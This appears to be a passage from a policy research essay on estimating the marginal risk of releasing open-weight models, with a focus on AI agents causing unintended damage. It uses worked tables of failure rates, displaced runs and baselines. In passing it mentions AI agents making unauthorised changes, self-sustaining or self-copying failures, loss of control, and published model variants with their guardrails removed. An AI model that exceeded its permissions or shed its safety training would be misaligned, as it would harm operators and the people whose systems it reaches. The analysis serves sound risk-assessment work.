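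Many defences against misuse try to deter or exclude a person. Laws threaten punishment, providers ban accounts, and sellers of dangerous materials check their customers. Deterrence doesn't work on an operator who isn't planning any harm. Liability can still encourage operators to take care, but the most important defences have to limit the damage regardless of intent, such as narrow permissions, backups, and security updates for the systems an agent might reach.

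**Marginal risk.** The assessor needs the change in the expected number of failures, not a comparison of what the models can do. Displaced runs are those that another model would have handled, and added runs are those that would not have happened at all. If every new run has the same failure rate, and so does every displaced run, the change is

(displaced runs + added runs) × new failure rate − displaced runs × old failure rate

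If losses differ in size, the assessor can multiply each term by the average loss per failure.

**Ease of defence.** Operators who want their agents to be safe will usually cooperate with defenders, which supports NTIA's view that unwanted harm is easier to prevent. Built-in safeguards are also more useful against agent failures than against misuse. Attackers can easily undo a model's safety training, but most well-meaning operators have no reason to. An assessor should therefore give safety training little weight when estimating misuse risk, but can count it for every run in which it still works when estimating the risk of agent failures.

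Some runs will use altered versions of a model. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that people have published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its guardrails. Suppose 5% of runs use such versions and fail twice in a million runs, while the rest fail once in 10 million. The altered versions would then cause about half of all failures. These rates are invented, and removing a model's refusals may have no such effect on routine office work. An assessor would have to test the popular variants as agents to find out.

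Besides the failure rate and the number of runs, the assessor has to state how far failures might coincide. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that customising open-weight models may make applications behave more differently from one another, which would make them less likely to fail together. But Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a popular base model could spread to many applications and cause failures in all of them. Customisation probably helps least with faults that survive fine-tuning.

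### The best model and the models people run

People who misuse models can choose whichever one serves them best. Suppose an attacker's best open-weight model succeeds in 5% of attempts. A new release that succeeds in 2% makes no difference to this attacker, while one that succeeds in 8% raises the risk. Even a perfectly safe release can't lower it, because the attacker can keep using the old model. (A safer model could still help defenders.)

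The total number of agent failures depends on all the models that ordinary operators run. A safer release can lower the total if people switch to it from a worse model, but a mediocre one can raise it just by being cheap and heavily used.

This affects which releases need the most scrutiny. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for models more capable than the best closed ones, and lighter measures for models well below that level. That order makes sense for misuse, but when the concern is agent failures, a modest model that millions of people can run on a laptop may need more testing than a powerful one that few can afford to run.

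Suppose operators start 10 million runs a year on an existing model that fails once in a million runs, so there are 10 failures a year. A new model then takes over 80% of those runs and attracts another 5 million. The table shows some of the possible results:

| Case | Failures a year, old model | Failures a year, new model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| New model fails once in 10 million runs | 2 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
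| Same, but only 20% of the old runs move | 8 | 0.7 | 8.7 |
| 80% move, but the added runs fail at 2 in a million | 2 | 10.8 | 12.8 |
| New model fails as often as the old one | 2 | 13 | 15 |

The third row could arise if the safer model is less convenient. An agent that often stops to ask for permission may lose users to one that finishes the job without asking, so operators' choices are correlated with the failure rate. In the fourth row, the low price attracts people who give agents wide access and don't watch them. The total therefore rises, even though the new model is ten times safer for everyone who switches from the old one.

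If the new model has the same failure rate across all its runs, it reduces total failures when the ratio of its failure rate to the old model's is less than the fraction of its runs that replace runs of the old model. Here that fraction is 8 million out of 13 million, so the new model must fail less than about 62% as often as the old one.

An assessor can therefore sometimes tell whether a release would raise or lower the total without knowing either failure rate. If the new model makes minor unauthorised changes a tenth as often as the old one in the same tests, this is some indirect evidence that it will also cause fewer serious failures, though better training might remove common mistakes and leave rare, serious ones untouched.

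The number of added runs may be the harder quantity to estimate. If use keeps growing as quickly as it has on OpenRouter, even a much safer model can be involved in more failures than its predecessor. In the example, a model that fails a tenth as often would raise the total number of failures if it added more than 72 million runs, nine times as many as it displaced. But a release doesn't cause all the growth that follows it. Operators might have started most of the new runs on another model anyway, and any such runs count as displaced rather than added.

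The chance of at least one failure is a poor measure of the risk added by a new release, just as it is a poor measure of the value of precautions. In the example's worst case, the chance rises only from 99.995% to 99.99997%, even though there are five more failures a year. By this measure, any new release seems to add less risk when existing models are more dangerous.

Dickson's claim that one powerful open model creates nearly as much risk as many has the same weakness when applied to ordinary agent failures. It may be right about the chance that at least one failure happens, but it doesn't account for the number of failures. The chance of at least one matters more for self-sustaining failures. If these occurred a hundredth as often as the failures in the example, the yearly chance of at least one would be 9.5% without the release, 3.2% with the safer model and 14% with a model that fails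 as often as the old one.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next. This follows from NTIA's condition that a marginal risk must go beyond existing open-weight models, and OpenAI's comparison with its rivals works the same way. A series of small increases can then add up to a large one without any single release appearing to do much harm. Suppose that existing models cause 10 failures a year, and that each of five releases adds 10% to the total before it:

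| Release | Failures a year | Increase over the previous total | Increase over the original total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 12.1 | 10% | 21% |
| Third | 13.3 | 10% | 33% |
| Fourth | 14.6 | 10% | 46% |
| Fifth | 16.1 | 10% | 61% |

An assessor who accepts increases of up to 15% over the previous total would approve all five, but one who allows up to 25% over the original total would object to the third.

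The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem and says that companies or regulators need a stable threshold for tolerable risk before they can use marginal risk properly. Wallace and colleagues warn in their own study that a series of releases could reach dangerous levels without a clear jump at any stage. They recommend considering absolute (total) risk alongside marginal risk. Özcan and colleagues criticise OpenAI's comparison for relying on "a moving target" and on internal rules without outside oversight. Within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba had released open-weight models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests.

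A fixed baseline can overstate the harm from a single release. Blocking the fifth release would not remove the increases from the first four, so holding its developer responsible for the whole 61% would make a model that adds 10% look about six times as harmful as it is. Comparing total failures with a fixed baseline can also hide improvements in safety. If each run becomes ten times safer but people run agents 20 times as often, the number of failures still doubles. An assessor should therefore report failures per million runs as well as the total.

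A moving baseline suits a developer deciding whether to publish a model, because it shows what that one release would change. A fixed baseline shows whether total risk has become intolerable, which a government can address with measures that affect every model, such as security rules for the systems agents can reach. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether cumulative trends in capability call for a different release threshold. For agent failures, developers would also have to review trends in use.

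A moving baseline can fall as well as rise. In the main example, a safer model lowers the total from 10 failures a year to 3.3. If the next release raises it to 5, that is an increase of about 50% over the previous total, but a baseline fixed at the original 10 would show only that failures had halved. An unsafe model leaves the baseline for agent failures gradually as people stop running it, whereas a dangerous capability stays in the baseline for misuse as long as copies and suitable hardware exist.

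Kapoor and colleagues also allow comparisons with hypothetical baselines. For example, a developer may expect a rival to publish an equally risky model in four months. If its own release would add five failures a year, and the rival's model would attract the same runs, publishing first adds only about 1.7 failures. This estimate can be fair, but if several developers each assume that the others will publish, all may conclude that their own release hardly matters, and nobody takes responsibility for the total. Avoiding this would require coordination, which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge their framework doesn't bring about.

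### Three replies

The structure of the present method can accommodate accidents, since all six steps can be adapted without adding a seventh. Tse and colleagues, from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, already include a category for accidents. They list two kinds: safety training that weakens during harmless fine-tuning, and flaws that spread from a base model to applications built on it. They also recommend new tests after any material change to a model's tools or abilities as an agent.

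However, the measurements haven't changed to match. Tse and colleagues still say that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. This is a good test for misuse, but it misses the five failures a year added in the main example by a new model with the same abilities and failure rate as the old one. Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse than offering a closed model does. That may be a fair reading of current evidence, but few researchers have looked for differences in who runs the agents and with what permissions, so it's a weak reason to leave the danger out of an assessment altogether.

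Another reply is that closed models receive more runs and so probably cause more failures, but the number of runs on closed models doesn't determine the marginal risk of an open-weight release. If closed models cause 90 failures a year and a new open-weight model causes 10 in runs that would not otherwise have happened, the release still adds 10. If it takes those runs from closed models that fail equally often, it adds none at first, but it could add some later if the provider would have corrected the closed model. Closed models may receive more runs worldwide, even if they don't on OpenRouter. That is a good argument for assessing closed releases in the same way, and NTIA says governments should manage the risks of both.

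The strongest reply is that restricting releases would itself do harm. NTIA warns that restrictions could slow safety research, make advanced models harder to scrutinise, and push investment and talent to other countries. Restrictions would also achieve less if those countries kept publishing similar models. Defenders would lose tools that they can adapt and run on their own computers, like those Hugging Face used to investigate the July 2026 attack. Kapoor and colleagues add that providers of closed models regularly retire them, which makes it hard for scientists to repeat one another's experiments.

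Agent failures strengthen this reply. If a regulator had blocked the safer model in the main example, operators would have stayed with the old one and had 6.7 more failures a year. An assessment that counts only the new model's 1.3 failures would leave this out. The harm a restriction does also depends on how strict it is. A developer can offer a model through its own service first, give researchers early access, or publish the weights later. NTIA recommends considering whether measures further downstream would work better than limiting access to weights. For example, narrow default permissions in a popular harness could prevent many accidents without keeping the model from anyone.

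### What a release assessment should report

A useful assessment would cover four quantities. The entries on the right come from the main example, with the assumption that the developer has tested the new model in 3 million realistic runs and seen no serious failure:

| Quantity | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | An estimate and its bounds, for each serious kind of failure and each common set of permissions | Best estimate 1 in 10 million; tests can't rule out 1 in a million |
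| Expected exposure | Runs over a stated period, including those of altered versions | 13 million in the first year |
| Displaced and added runs | Where the displaced runs come from, and who starts the added ones | 8 million from the older model, 5 million new |
| Worst credible harm | The largest loss from one failure, and whether it could sustain itself | Loss of a company's records; no sign of self-copying |

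With these figures, the release could change the total from 10 failures a year to anywhere between 2, if the new model never fails, and 15. The tests therefore don't show whether the release would do good or harm. The assessment has to include these bounds because a best estimate of 3.3 alone would hide that uncertainty.

The developer could resolve the question with a larger test of about 4.9 million runs. If none failed, it could say with 95% confidence that the total won't rise, assuming it knows the old failure rate and has the numbers of runs right. That test would be expensive, but showing that the model will probably never fail during its whole life would cost far more.

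Developers could collect those runs by offering a model as a hosted service before releasing its weights. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested it first, then more people gained access, including through a hosted service, and the weights came last. Z.AI did this because of concerns about dual use, but developers could use the same approach to measure exposure and failures among ordinary customers before they irreversibly release the weights. The results would still underestimate the risk if people who later run the model privately give it wider permissions or monitor it less.

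Developers can't supply all the data needed themselves. Casper and colleagues note that poor information about how open-weight models spread makes it hard to weigh the models' drawbacks against their benefits. Hosts could report how many runs come from customers who previously used another model, and harness developers could survey users about permissions. Added runs could be estimated by asking new operators what they would have done without the model, although people are often bad at answering such questions. NTIA considers marginal risks extremely hard to quantify even when a model's performance is known (*Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*). A wide range with stated assumptions would therefore be more credible than a single number.

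The assessment also needs a rule for turning these quantities into a decision. NTIA's report includes a template for the danger that AI helps someone make a weapon. It lists possible responses for each combination of the expertise a person would need and how easily they could get the materials. A version for agents could use the expected number of failures and the worst credible harm instead. Frequent but small losses might call for safer default permissions, while even a small expected number of self-sustaining failures could justify delaying publication of the weights.
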